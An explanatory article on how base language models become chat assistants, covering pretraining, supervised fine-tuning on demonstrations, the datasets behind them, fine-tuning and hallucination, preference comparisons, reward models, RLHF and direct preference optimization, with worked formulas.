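# The training data that turns a base language model into a chat assistant, and why it is hard to obtain

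## What does a model trained only to predict the next word lack?

A chat assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude is a language model, a program that assigns probabilities to text and uses them to write. Its developers train it in two broad stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict what comes next in a vast body of writing, much of it from the web. The resulting model can continue almost any document but often fails to answer a plain question. In the second stage, post-training, developers train the model further to turn it into an assistant. Post-training data consists of example conversations, judgments about which of two answers is better, written rules, and tasks whose results a computer can check. Somebody usually has to make this data on purpose, whereas web pages already exist in enormous numbers.

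### Tokens and prediction

A language model reads and writes in tokens. A token is usually a word or part of a word, but it can also be a punctuation mark or a single character. For English, OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb of four characters, or three-quarters of a word, per token. Capitalization and spacing can change the token, so "red", "Red" and "red" with a space in front may be three different tokens. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence on six openly released models, lists 250,624 tokens for the five larger models and 64,256 for the smallest. The smallest model therefore splits the same text into more tokens.

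Given some text, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example "Instead of turning left, she turned", which could sensibly continue with "right", "around" or "back". To write, the software picks one token, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and runs the model again. It repeats this step a few thousand times to produce a long answer.

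Training works on real documents. At each position the software compares the model's probabilities with the token that actually came next, then adjusts the model's parameters (the billions of numbers that determine its output) to make that token more probable. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) gives the quantity that pretraining maximises:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right]$$

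Here $x$ is a text of $T$ tokens from the corpus $D$, $\theta$ stands for the parameters, and $P_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$ is the probability the model assigns to the token at position $t$ based on the tokens before it. If the next word is "right" and the model gave it a probability of one half, that position contributes −0.69 to the sum. A probability of one in a hundred would contribute −4.6. Training pushes the sum up towards zero. The formula depends only on these probabilities, with no term for whether a sentence is true or useful, and a page of quiz questions counts as much as an equally long page of answers.

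To predict the next word well, a model has to learn procedures, rules, facts and something about people. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), an essay from the AI company Anthropic, gives the example of a page that reads "What is 347 × 28?" followed by the start of a worked solution. Continuing it correctly requires the procedure for long multiplication. Continuing the record of a chess game requires the rules of chess, and continuing a forum argument requires some grasp of the people in it, their aims and their ways of writing. Similarly, a model that puts a high probability on "Paris" after "The capital of France is" has stored that fact in some form.

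Developers now usually pretrain language models on five to fifty trillion tokens of text or more, according to Lambert's *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* (2026). The largest K2-Horizon model was pretrained on 15.1 trillion. A language model that has been pretrained but not yet trained as an assistant is called a base model. It can already have most of the finished assistant's abilities. On the multiple-choice exam questions in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the base model and the post-trained model did equally well on average, so what a base model lacks is mostly not knowledge.

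### What a base model does with a question

As an invented example, suppose someone gives a base model only the text "What is the capital of France?" On the web, that question could open a geography worksheet and be followed by "What is the capital of Spain? What is the capital of Italy?" It could also be the title of a forum thread, followed by a user complaining that people should look these things up. On a page of riddles, the next line could be "The letter F", and on many pages it would be "Paris". All four are plausible continuations, so none is an error by the standard the model was trained on. The model gives each some probability, and because the software picks tokens partly at random, different runs may produce different ones.

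Real base models behave like this. When OpenAI released InstructGPT, a version of its GPT-3 model trained to follow instructions, OpenAI researcher Jan Leike described how the original GPT-3 responded to a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old. He said it might well continue with "Please explain climate change to a six-year old" and then the same request about the big bang (Kahn, 2022, *OpenAI says its making progress on “The Alignment Problem”*). This is a good guess at what comes next, because a sentence like that could easily appear in a list of similar requests.

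Newer models do the same. Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance*, asked three base models for a creative solution to the problems of Clara, an overworked pre-medical student. Llama 3.1 offered no solution and added another question, about how Clara could decide what to do. Gemma 3 continued with a note about partial credit, as if the text were an exam paper. These are selected examples of something base models sometimes do. Cheng and colleagues also found that in programming tasks, the base models frequently wrote nothing when a prompt ended with the mark that closes a block of code, probably because that mark often came at the end of a document in their training text.

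A base model can also give the correct answer and fail to stop there. Lambert shows the base version of Llama 3.1 405B completing "The president of the United States in 2006 was". It correctly gives George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona, because nothing in its training marked the name as the place to stop.

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper that introduced InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues describe a mismatch between the training objective, predicting the next token on a web page, and the objective people want, which is to "follow the user's instructions helpfully and safely". The two overlap because many web pages contain helpful answers, which is why base models look so promising. But better prediction does not close the gap, because a perfect predictor would reproduce worksheets,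 quarrels and riddles in the same proportions in which they follow such questions on the web. It would also reproduce mistakes. When OpenAI announced GPT-4, it described a pretraining corpus that included correct and incorrect solutions to maths problems, weak and strong reasoning, and statements that contradict themselves. A model can fit all of this data well without favouring the correct solution when a user asks for one.

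### How far prompting goes

A base model's continuation depends on the text before it, so one remedy is to choose that text carefully. "The capital of France is" will get "Paris" far more reliably than "What is the capital of France?" will. A more general method is to write the start of a document that a helpful answer would naturally continue. Marks and colleagues describe a 2021 set-up in which Amanda Askell and colleagues placed fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant before the user's request. The base model continued the pattern and worked as a rudimentary assistant, although it was still only predicting text.

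Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, measured the effect. They gave several base models 500 maths questions, both bare and inside a template that introduces a conversation between a user and an assistant who solves problems. Another model judged whether each response answered the question or merely continued it. The Llama and DeepSeek models answered more often inside a suitable template, but the effect of a template depends heavily on the model. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a maths model from the Chinese company Alibaba, averaged 38.2 per cent on five maths tests with the bare questions and zero with the conversation template that helped the others.

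Researchers can work around this by trying several wordings, and Cheng and colleagues removed the troublesome code marks by hand. But customers of a product type whatever they like, and few will rephrase a question as the opening of a document that would contain its answer. OpenAI wrote in *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) that careful prompts could get GPT-3 to perform tasks, but that the model could still produce untruthful or toxic text. Ouyang and colleagues report that labellers (people paid to write or judge answers) preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 even when GPT-3 was given a prompt of worked examples.

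Even a well-worded prompt only selects among the kinds of text a model has already learned to continue. Developers have to decide many things that web text doesn't settle, such as how long an answer should be, when to admit ignorance, and which requests to refuse. A long enough prompt can state some of these choices, but the model may continue the document without following them.

Many recent base models seem to have been pretrained partly on the kind of data used to make chat assistants. In the test by Liu and colleagues, the Qwen2.5 base models answered every question without a template, while DeepSeek-V3-Base answered the smallest share, which led the team to call it nearly a pure base model. They hypothesize that Qwen's developers put question-and-answer text into pretraining. *Right Question is Already Half the Answer* (2025) offers the same explanation, citing Qwen's own account of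 a corpus that mixed web pages with question-and-answer pairs written by an earlier chat model. The K2 Team also lists instruction-following data among its pretraining sets. If this explanation is right, these models support the diagnosis, since they learned to answer questions from pretraining text that already contained much of what developers would otherwise add later.

### Four sources of further signal

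To favour the answer over the worksheet, training needs information that the bare corpus does not supply. Developers get it from four main sources.

The most direct kind of data to add is an answer to imitate. Someone writes "The capital of France is Paris" beneath the question "What is the capital of France?", and the model learns to reproduce that answer. A prompt paired with such an answer is called a demonstration, and training on demonstrations is called supervised fine-tuning, or SFT. The model is still trained to predict the next token, but now on text in which a good answer reliably follows each question.

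Another source is people's judgments about which of two answers is better. Lambert compares two explanations of the moon landing meant for a six-year-old. One describes the Apollo program and a successful lunar landing, and the other describes people who built a special rocket, walked around and came home safely. Almost anyone can tell which suits the child, even if they would struggle to write it or to define what makes it better. A record of such a choice is called a preference comparison. Developers can use many of these comparisons to train a reward model, which scores any answer, and then train the assistant to produce answers that score well. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

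Developers can also write rules for the assistant, such as one that forbids instructions for making a weapon or one that requires it to state its uncertainty about a medical question. People or models then judge answers against these rules, and a single rule can apply to thousands of prompts that no labeller has seen. For GPT-4, OpenAI had a model classify responses to safety-related prompts, and used the results to train GPT-4 to refuse content that the company's usage guidelines disallowed.

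For some tasks, a program can judge the answer by comparing a final number with the known solution or running a piece of software against its tests. The score from such an automatic check is called a verifiable reward. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that Mellum 2 was trained with these rewards because every prompt in its reinforcement learning data allowed an unambiguous check, which avoided the errors of a trained reward model. An automatic check could confirm the answer "Paris", but it could not determine which account of the moon landing suits a six-year-old better.

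### Post-training and its usual order

Post-training is all the training after pretraining that turns a base model into an assistant. In the classic order, which comes from Ouyang and colleagues, developers train the model on demonstrations, then collect comparisons and fit a reward model to them, then use reinforcement learning against that reward model. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats this sequence as standard but adds that developers rarely go through it just once in production, since they keep collecting comparisons and updating the reward model.

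Demonstrations come before reinforcement learning because, as *What Broke & Why* (2026) points out, reinforcement learning can only strengthen attempts a model already makes. If a model answers every question with more questions, there is nothing to reward. But another method can sometimes replace demonstrations. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1-Zero model by reinforcement learning straight from a base model, using a conversation template to draw out the first answers.

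Recipes have since moved further from the classic one. *What Broke & Why* reports that for reasoning tasks and agents (models that carry out many-step work with tools), developers often skip the preference stage and go from demonstrations to verifiable rewards. Many also add mid-training, which continues next-token prediction on more carefully chosen text. For its largest model, the K2 Team included instruction-following data and records of agents at work in mid-training. It then ran reinforcement learning separately in five domains, merged the five resulting models, and applied a final round of SFT to repair the remaining weaknesses. Presumably, reinforcement learning could come before that round because mid-training had already supplied examples of the behaviour it was to strengthen.

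## How do example conversations teach a model to answer?

Supervised fine-tuning still trains the model to predict the next token, so developers must decide how to mark each speaker in the text of a conversation and which tokens the model should learn to produce.

### Writing a conversation down

Developers usually store a conversation as a list of messages, each with a role. A system message gives background instructions, such as a persona to adopt. User messages hold what the person typed, and assistant messages hold the replies. One of the 10,000 examples in Hugging Face's 2023 dataset *No Robots* opens with a system message about Bunny, a timid chatbot that stutters. The user asks when the Library of Alexandria burned down, and the assistant stammers that it thinks 48 BC but isn't sure. The user asks two more questions, and the assistant stutters through both answers. Examples like this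 train a model to follow the system message in every reply.

A language model reads a single string of tokens, so a short piece of code, the chat template, joins the messages into one. It puts a special marker and the name of the role before each message, and another marker after it. In an example from Lambert's *Lecture 2*, the system message asks for the style of a pirate, and the user asks how many helicopters a human can eat in one sitting. The string ends with the marker that opens the assistant's turn. The model writes from there until it produces the marker that closes a turn, and the software then stops it. The closing marker provides the stopping point that a base model lacks, because it is a token that the model can learn to predict.

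Model families use different markers. Lambert warns that even a small mismatch between the template and the program that cuts text into tokens can break training. Formats have grown more complicated because an assistant may now reason or use tools before it replies. OpenAI's Harmony format separates the assistant's output into three channels: reasoning hidden from the user, calls to tools, and the final reply.

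### The loss, and what an update does

During training the model assigns probabilities at every position in the string, including the positions of the user's words. Developers usually ignore its predictions for the system and user messages, a practice known as prompt masking. The model still reads those messages as context, but only the assistant's tokens count towards the loss, the number that training tries to reduce. In a conversation with several turns, developers can count every assistant reply or only the last one. The loss is

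$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{t \in A} \log P_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

where $A$ is the set of positions that hold the assistant's tokens and $|A|$ is their number. This is the pretraining formula with the sign reversed, so that lower is better, and with an average over the assistant's tokens in place of a sum over the whole text.

An invented demonstration answers "What is the capital of France?" with three tokens: "Paris", a full stop and the closing marker. Partway through training, the model might give "Paris" a probability of 0.5, the full stop 0.2 and the closing marker 0.8. The full stop gets only 0.2 because the model gives more probability to a comma, which would lead into further facts about the city. The three losses are 0.69, 1.61 and 0.22. Before rounding, they add up to 2.53, an average of 0.84 per token.

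To produce its probabilities, the model first computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The slope of the summed loss with respect to each score has a simple form. For the token in the demonstration it is the token's probability minus one, and for every other token it is just that token's probability. The slopes for the three correct tokens are therefore −0.5, −0.8 and −0.2. The full stop gets the strongest push upwards because the model predicted it worst, and each rival token gets a push downwards in proportion to the probability it had. The software traces these slopes back through the network to the parameters and moves each parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

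$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla L(\theta)$$

According to Lambert, the step size $\eta$ is typically around 0.00001 in fine-tuning, compared with 0.0003 in pretraining. The smaller steps help keep the model from overfitting to a much narrower body of text. If a series of steps raised the three probabilities to 0.6, 0.35 and 0.85, the total loss would fall from 2.53 to 1.72. The probability of the whole answer, the product of the three, would rise from 8 per cent to about 18 per cent.

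The model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so these training steps also change how it responds to other questions. Thousands of demonstrations cover different subjects, but in each one a user asks a question, an answer follows, and the answer ends. Learning this shared pattern lets the model answer questions that no demonstration contained.

### Where demonstrations come from

The first large collections reused datasets that researchers had spent years building for separate language tasks, such as translation or deciding whether a film review is favourable. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) took 62 of these datasets and wrote ten instruction templates for each. Some templates reversed the task, so a dataset of labelled reviews also yielded requests to write a review. The team fine-tuned a Google model with 137 billion parameters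 on the combined data and called the result FLAN.

To find out whether FLAN had learned to follow instructions in general, Wei and colleagues sorted the datasets into twelve types of task and left out of training all the data of the type they were testing. Given only an instruction, FLAN did better than GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets. A model trained on the same inputs and outputs without instructions, such as an English sentence followed directly by its French translation, did much worse on new types of task. Training on more types of task also helped. Instructions made little difference on tasks that already took the form of an unfinished sentence, because a base model already continues text.

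In a parallel project, *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2021), Webson, Raffel and colleagues built a model named T0. They collected 2,073 templates from 36 contributors, covering 177 datasets. One dataset contains pairs of sentences with a label for whether the first implies the second. A template can turn each pair into the question "If {Premise} is true, is it also true that {Hypothesis}?", with "yes", "maybe" or "no" as the target answer. T0 matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 datasets from types of task it had not trained on, though it was about a sixteenth of the size. Using more templates per dataset also made the model less sensitive to the wording of a request.

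The two projects got different results with small models. Wei and colleagues found that instruction data made FLAN models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at new tasks, and suggested that learning some forty tasks had used up the models' capacity. T0 has only 11 billion parameters and improved a great deal. It also has a different architecture and more varied templates, so size alone probably doesn't explain why the small FLAN models got worse.

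Many targets in this data are a word or a label rather than a full answer, such as a letter of complaint or a holiday plan. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues had labellers write full answers, some of them to prompts that customers had sent to OpenAI's models. Hugging Face modelled its No Robots dataset on that data. Nearly half of the examples in No Robots (4,560) are requests for new writing, 1,240 are open questions, and only 350 involve code.

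The software company Databricks had its own employees write training data for its Dolly model. It had first built Dolly on demonstrations that Stanford researchers generated through OpenAI's service. SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that OpenAI's terms forbid using its service to create competing models, so customers could not use Dolly commercially. Databricks then held a contest in which employees answered original questions, such as why people like comedy movies. Close to 5,000 employees in 40 countries produced 15,000 pairs of prompts and answers, according to Tech Brew's *Why Databricks tapped its entire workforce to write training data* (2023). Ali Ghodsi, the company's chief executive, conceded that his staff do not represent the world's population.

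More than 13,500 volunteers contributed most of the OpenAssistant project's 161,443 messages, which span 35 languages. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes how the website split the work into small tasks. One volunteer wrote an opening prompt, others replied as the assistant, and others continued as the user, so each prompt could grow into a tree of possible conversations. Volunteers supplied prompts far more readily than good replies. Writing prompts was so popular that the organisers held a lottery to decide which ones to continue. Replying as the assistant took more care and often outside research, and the site awarded extra points for it. Of the 66,497 trees in the final dataset, 52,159 consist of a single prompt with no reply, and only 10,968 are complete.

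Developers also write small sets of conversations about the assistant itself. A base model can't reliably give its own name or maker, because most of its pretraining text was written before it existed. That text may well contain many conversations with ChatGPT, so a new model can introduce itself as ChatGPT. A few example conversations where a user asks "Who made you?" and the assistant gives the right name and company can correct this. Similar examples teach the model how to describe itself. In one that Lambert shows, the assistant replies to "How are you doing?" that it is a computer program without feelings but is working as expected.

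In many fine-tuning sets today, another model wrote most of the answers, often to prompts that people wrote. Lambert adds that developers still need human demonstrations for unfamiliar tasks, such as professional work in healthcare and law.

### How many demonstrations does a model need?

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested how few demonstrations a base model needs. They fine-tuned Meta's 65-billion-parameter base model LLaMA on 1,000 demonstrations, about 750,000 tokens, without preference comparisons or reinforcement learning. They took 400 examples from the question-and-answer sites of Stack Exchange, 200 from the how-to site wikiHow, 150 from a Reddit forum for short fiction and 50 from an older collection of language tasks, and wrote the remaining 200 themselves. They wanted varied prompts and answers in a similar style. From Stack Exchange, for example, they kept only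 highly rated answers of moderate length and dropped any written in the first person.

Crowd workers then compared LIMA's answers to 300 prompts with those of other assistants. They rated LIMA's answer as equal or better in 43 per cent of comparisons with GPT-4 and 65 per cent of comparisons with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF. LIMA also did better than the same base model trained on 52,000 machine-written demonstrations.

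Further tests with a smaller LLaMA model suggested why so few examples were enough. With the number of examples held at 2,000, filtering the Stack Exchange answers for quality and style raised the average helpfulness score by half a point on a six-point scale. Using up to sixteen times as many filtered examples from the same source brought no improvement. The large model also needed very few sample dialogues to handle longer conversations. Without any, it failed in 15 of 42 replies. After Zhou and colleagues added 30, it failed in 1 of 46.

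Thirty dialogues can hardly have taught a model to converse from scratch. Zhou and colleagues proposed the "superficial alignment hypothesis", which holds that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training teaches it which format to use with people. Their main evidence is preference ratings, though, and people can prefer a well-presented wrong answer. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) reports that a model tuned on LIMA's examples won more comparisons on school maths problems than one tuned on 1,000 maths examples, even though many of its answers were wrong. LIMA was also less dependable than a commercial product. Its training set contained only 13 refusals or partial refusals, and the model responded safely to 6 of 10 malicious prompts.

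Developers have since moved to much larger sets. Lambert recalls that soon after ChatGPT appeared, about 10,000 good human-written examples could match the best results. He says developers now usually use about a million prompts for a general assistant. The fine-tuning set for Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024, held about 300 million tokens, 400 times as many as LIMA's. The set for Olmo 3, about a year later, held about 20 billion tokens, largely because demonstrations for reasoning models include long worked solutions. Lambert still considers 1,000 to 10,000 good examples enough for a single narrow domain.

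In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) trained the same base model, Qwen 3 4B, once on 3,468 OpenAssistant conversations and once on the larger Tülu 3 set. On a test of instructions that a program can check, such as a length limit, the model followed 57.5 per cent after training on OpenAssistant and 71.7 per cent after training on Tülu 3. With Tülu 3, it also scored higher on a programming test (89.3, up from 83.8) but lower on school maths (80.7, down from 83.6). The sets differ in content as well as size, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of quantity. But the results fit what Wei and colleagues found about task types, and a larger set is most useful when it covers things the smaller one left out. The results need not contradict LIMA, whose plateau came from adding more examples of the same kind.

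### Demonstrations that go beyond what the model knows

A demonstration teaches a way of answering, but it also contains facts. Suppose a labeller writes a biography of an obscure chemist about whom the base model has stored nothing. The loss still rewards the model for producing the chemist's birthplace. Researchers had long suspected that such examples teach a model to state things it has no basis for.

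Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, ran a controlled test on PaLM 2-S, a Google base model, using short factual questions such as where a town is or who founded a company. They asked the model each question many times, varying the prompt among ten sets of worked examples. If it never gave the right answer, they classed the fact as unknown. They sorted the other facts into three grades by how reliably the model produced them. Then they fine-tuned the model on training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on questions that were in none of those sets.

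The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. If training stopped at the best point, after five to ten passes through the data, it had picked up few of them and they did little harm. With longer training it learned them all, and its accuracy on other questions fell. A model trained only on unknown facts scored 37.5 per cent at the best stopping point and 25.8 per cent after fifty passes. On facts that the base model had always got right, its score dropped from 95.6 to 55.8 per cent. Across all the runs, a straight line described the relation well:

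$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{|D|}$$

Here $|D|$ is the number of examples in the set, and the two $N$s are the numbers of known and unknown examples the model has learned so far. Learning a new fact lowered accuracy about as much as learning to express a known one raised it.

A model trained on facts it produced some of the time scored 43.6 per cent, while one trained only on facts it already produced every time scored 40.5, even though those facts looked like safer training material. Training on partly known facts seems to help a model retrieve similar ones. Gekhman and colleagues accept that most knowledge comes from pretraining, but argue from this result that fine-tuning teaches more than style.

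They tested only one model, and only on short answers, but Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues have since found the same pattern in Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models (*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, 2026). In their main experiment, accuracy on known facts outside the training set peaked at 93 per cent, then fell by about 15 percentage points as the model learned new facts. When the training set contained only known facts, accuracy held steady.

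Kaplan and colleagues doubt, however, that the model is learning a habit of guessing. They taught it which countries a set of invented places belonged to. Some places had plausible names, such as Bergadena, made from pieces of Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random codes for names. If new facts simply taught the model to guess, both kinds should reduce its accuracy on real places equally. With a million invented places, that accuracy fell by 39 points when the names were plausible and by at most 4 when they were codes. They conclude that new facts mostly interfere with stored facts about similar names. In support of this, adding a penalty for drifting away from the predictions of an earlier copy of the model cut the loss of accuracy from about 15 points to 2, while the model still learned the new facts.

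Their measure counts only wrong answers to questions that the model used to get right. It does not cover the chemist's case, in which the model never knew the answer and supplies one anyway. Becker and colleagues come closer to that. They broke the OpenAssistant answers into single claims and questioned the base model to see which of them it could recall. They then built three training sets with the same prompts, the same 302 refusals and the same number of full answers, in which all, half or none of the factual claims were known to the model. Afterwards they asked each model for biographies of 500 people:

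| Known share of factual claims in training | Refusals out of 500 | Correct claims | Share of claims that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 214 | 2,679 | 51.8% |
| Half | 13 | 4,268 | 39.5% |
| None | 4 | 3,680 | 39.1% |

The model trained on known claims was more accurate mainly because it declined to write about people it knew little about, and it gave fewer correct facts in total. Still, all three models had trained on the same number of refusals and only this one refused often, as one would expect if demonstrations full of unfamiliar facts teach a model to answer regardless of what it knows. Guessing and interference may both occur, and produce different errors. Training on claims that were half unknown was as bad as training on claims that were all unknown. The Tülu 3 set did not solve the problem either. Only 34.4 per cent of the claims in that model's biographies were correct,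 compared with 36.0 per cent with the small OpenAssistant set.

The effect of new facts also depends on how they are distributed among known ones. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, trained models on invented people, each with a birth year, a death year, a university and a subject of study. When every example of one kind of fact, such as the university, was new to the model, its accuracy on known facts of that kind fell by more than half. The damage was much smaller when the same number of new facts were mixed with known facts of the same kind. Adding a small amount of known material near the end of training repaired much of the damage.

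Developers can respond to these results by stopping training early, removing unfamiliar facts, or replacing the answers to unfamiliar questions with "I don't know". When Gekhman and colleagues replaced the answers in a set that was half unknown, accuracy on the questions the model answered held at 61.8 per cent however long they trained, although it answered fewer than 60 per cent of all the questions. *Gamayun's Path to Multilingual Mastery* (Gamayun Team, 2025) describes a preventive approach for a small multilingual model. The developers generated about 380,000 multiple-choice questions for fine-tuning, using only documents of the kind used in the model's pretraining, and cited Gekhman and colleagues as the reason.

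### One target for each prompt

A demonstration shows the model only one acceptable answer, even when it contains no unfamiliar facts. In the worked example, the target was "Paris" and a full stop. A reply beginning "The capital of France is" would have been just as good. But each update lowers the probability of "The" as the first token by the same rule that lowers the probability of "Lyon". In a longer answer, a wrong date may raise the loss no more than a harmless change of wording. If the labeller wrote a mediocre answer, the loss is lowest when the model reproduces it.

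The loss is therefore a poor guide to answer quality. Zhou and colleagues tracked perplexity, the exponential of the average loss (about 2.3 in the worked example), and found that it did not correlate with the quality of LIMA's answers. They chose the final version of the model by reading its answers to 50 prompts. The OpenAssistant volunteers ranked different replies to the same prompt. Supervised fine-tuning can train a model to copy the top-ranked reply, but it can't use the ranking of the others.

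## How do people's comparisons of answers become a training signal?

Developers can learn from the replies that a labeller ranked second or third only if their training method uses the ranking itself. Ranking is also less work for labellers, because judging replies is usually easier than writing them.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues used this difference before chat assistants existed, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). They wanted a simulated robot to do a backflip, which is hard to define in a formula and hard for a person to demonstrate with the robot's body. People watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips and chose the better clip in each pair. About an hour of this feedback was enough to teach the backflip.

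A comparison also contains less information than a demonstration. Lambert points out in *Preference Data* that the chosen answer need not be good. If both answers are wrong, the labeller picks the one that is less wrong.

### What the labeller's screen records

Many interfaces show two answers side by side with a graded scale between them. A five-point scale runs from "A is much better" to "B is much better", with a tie in the middle. Anthropic used an eight-point scale with no midpoint for its early assistants, so even an undecided labeller had to lean one way. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) dropped every comparison marked with the weakest preference and gave the rest equal weight in training, however strong the preference.

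Christiano and colleagues gave people two options besides picking the better of two clips. If someone marked the clips as equally good, the software recorded half a vote for each, which pulled their scores closer together in training. If someone said they could not compare the clips, the software discarded the pair.

A thumbs-up button records even less, since the user judges one answer without seeing an alternative. Developers need other methods to train on these votes, or they can use the votes only to monitor a product. Labellers can also rate single answers from 1 to 5, and developers can pair a high-rated answer with a lower-rated one. But one labeller's 4 may be another's 3, and a direct comparison avoids that problem. Lambert says developers mostly train on relative judgments and keep ratings as supplementary information.

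For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues had labellers rank between four and nine answers to each prompt. A ranking of $K$ answers settles every pair among them, and there are

$$\frac{K(K-1)}{2}$$

such pairs. Four answers give 6 pairs and nine give 36, so ranking is a fast way to collect comparisons. The 36 pairs are not 36 independent judgments, however. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, each answer turned up in as many as eight separate updates, and the reward model overfitted after a single pass. They solved this by processing all the pairs from one prompt together. This also saved computation, because the model had to read each answer only once.

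### From choices to scores

A reward model usually begins as a copy of the fine-tuned language model. Developers replace the layer that gives a probability for every token with one that gives a single number. To link that number to people's choices, they use a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l) = \sigma(\Delta), \qquad \Delta = r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

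Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the answer the labeller chose, $y_l$ the one the labeller rejected, and $r$ the reward model's score. The function $\sigma$ turns $\Delta$, the difference between the scores, into a probability. Equal scores give one half, and a large lead for the chosen answer gives a probability close to one. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the choice the labeller actually made, averaged over the comparisons:

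$$L(r) = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(\Delta)\big]$$

Suppose the reward model gives one account of the moon landing a score of 1.2 and another a score of 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the predicted chance that a labeller prefers the first account is 0.69. The loss is 0.37 if the labeller does prefer it, and 1.17 if the labeller prefers the other account, which the model gave a probability of only 0.31.

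The correction is also larger when the labeller's choice is more surprising. The slope of the loss pushes the two scores apart with a strength of 0.31 if the labeller agrees with the prediction, and towards each other with a strength of 0.69 if the labeller disagrees. Over thousands of pairs, the reward model learns which features chosen answers tend to have, and can then score answers that no labeller has read.

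Only differences between scores matter. Scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would give the same prediction as any other pair 0.8 apart. Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scale so that the labellers' own demonstrations averaged zero. Differences are also what matter in chess ratings, which are measured in Elo points. Bai and colleagues equate one point of reward with about 174 Elo points, so a gap of 0.8 is about 139 Elo points. Bai and colleagues also checked the predicted probabilities against people's choices on new pairs, and found them accurate for a reward model trained only on judgments of helpfulness.

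### Reinforcement learning against the reward model

RLHF repeats a short cycle many thousands of times. The software takes a prompt, which doesn't need a human-written answer. The assistant in training samples an answer token by token, and the reward model scores the finished text. A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the assistant's parameters to make the answer's tokens more probable if the answer scored better than expected for that prompt, and less probable if it scored worse. Early work mostly used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which also limits how much the model can change in one update.

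If developers rewarded the score alone, the assistant could drift towards strange text that happens to score well. They therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the model that RLHF started with:

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the assistant now gives the answer, $\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability under the starting model, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and an answer with a score of 1.2 has become four times as probable as it was under the starting model, the penalty is 0.14 and the reward is 1.06. If the answer has become a thousand times as probable, the penalty is 0.69 and the reward is 0.51. The logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, averaged over the assistant's answers, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure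 of how far one probability distribution differs from another.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) says the penalty discourages the model from settling on a single way of answering and keeps its answers similar to those on which the reward model was trained. When training InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues found that RLHF lowered the model's results on several public language tests, so they mixed in some next-token training on pretraining text, which reversed much of the decline.

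### Direct preference optimization

RLHF is costly to run, because several large models must work together while the assistant keeps writing new answers. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to train the assistant on the comparisons themselves. They started from a known result about the model that does best under the penalised reward:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

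This ideal model takes each answer's probability under the starting model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and multiplies it by a factor that grows with the reward. The same equation can be solved for the reward, which then equals $\beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term is very expensive to compute. But the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two answers to the same prompt, so the term cancels. What remains is the DPO loss:

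$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[h(y_w) - h(y_l)]\big)\Big], \qquad h(y) = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

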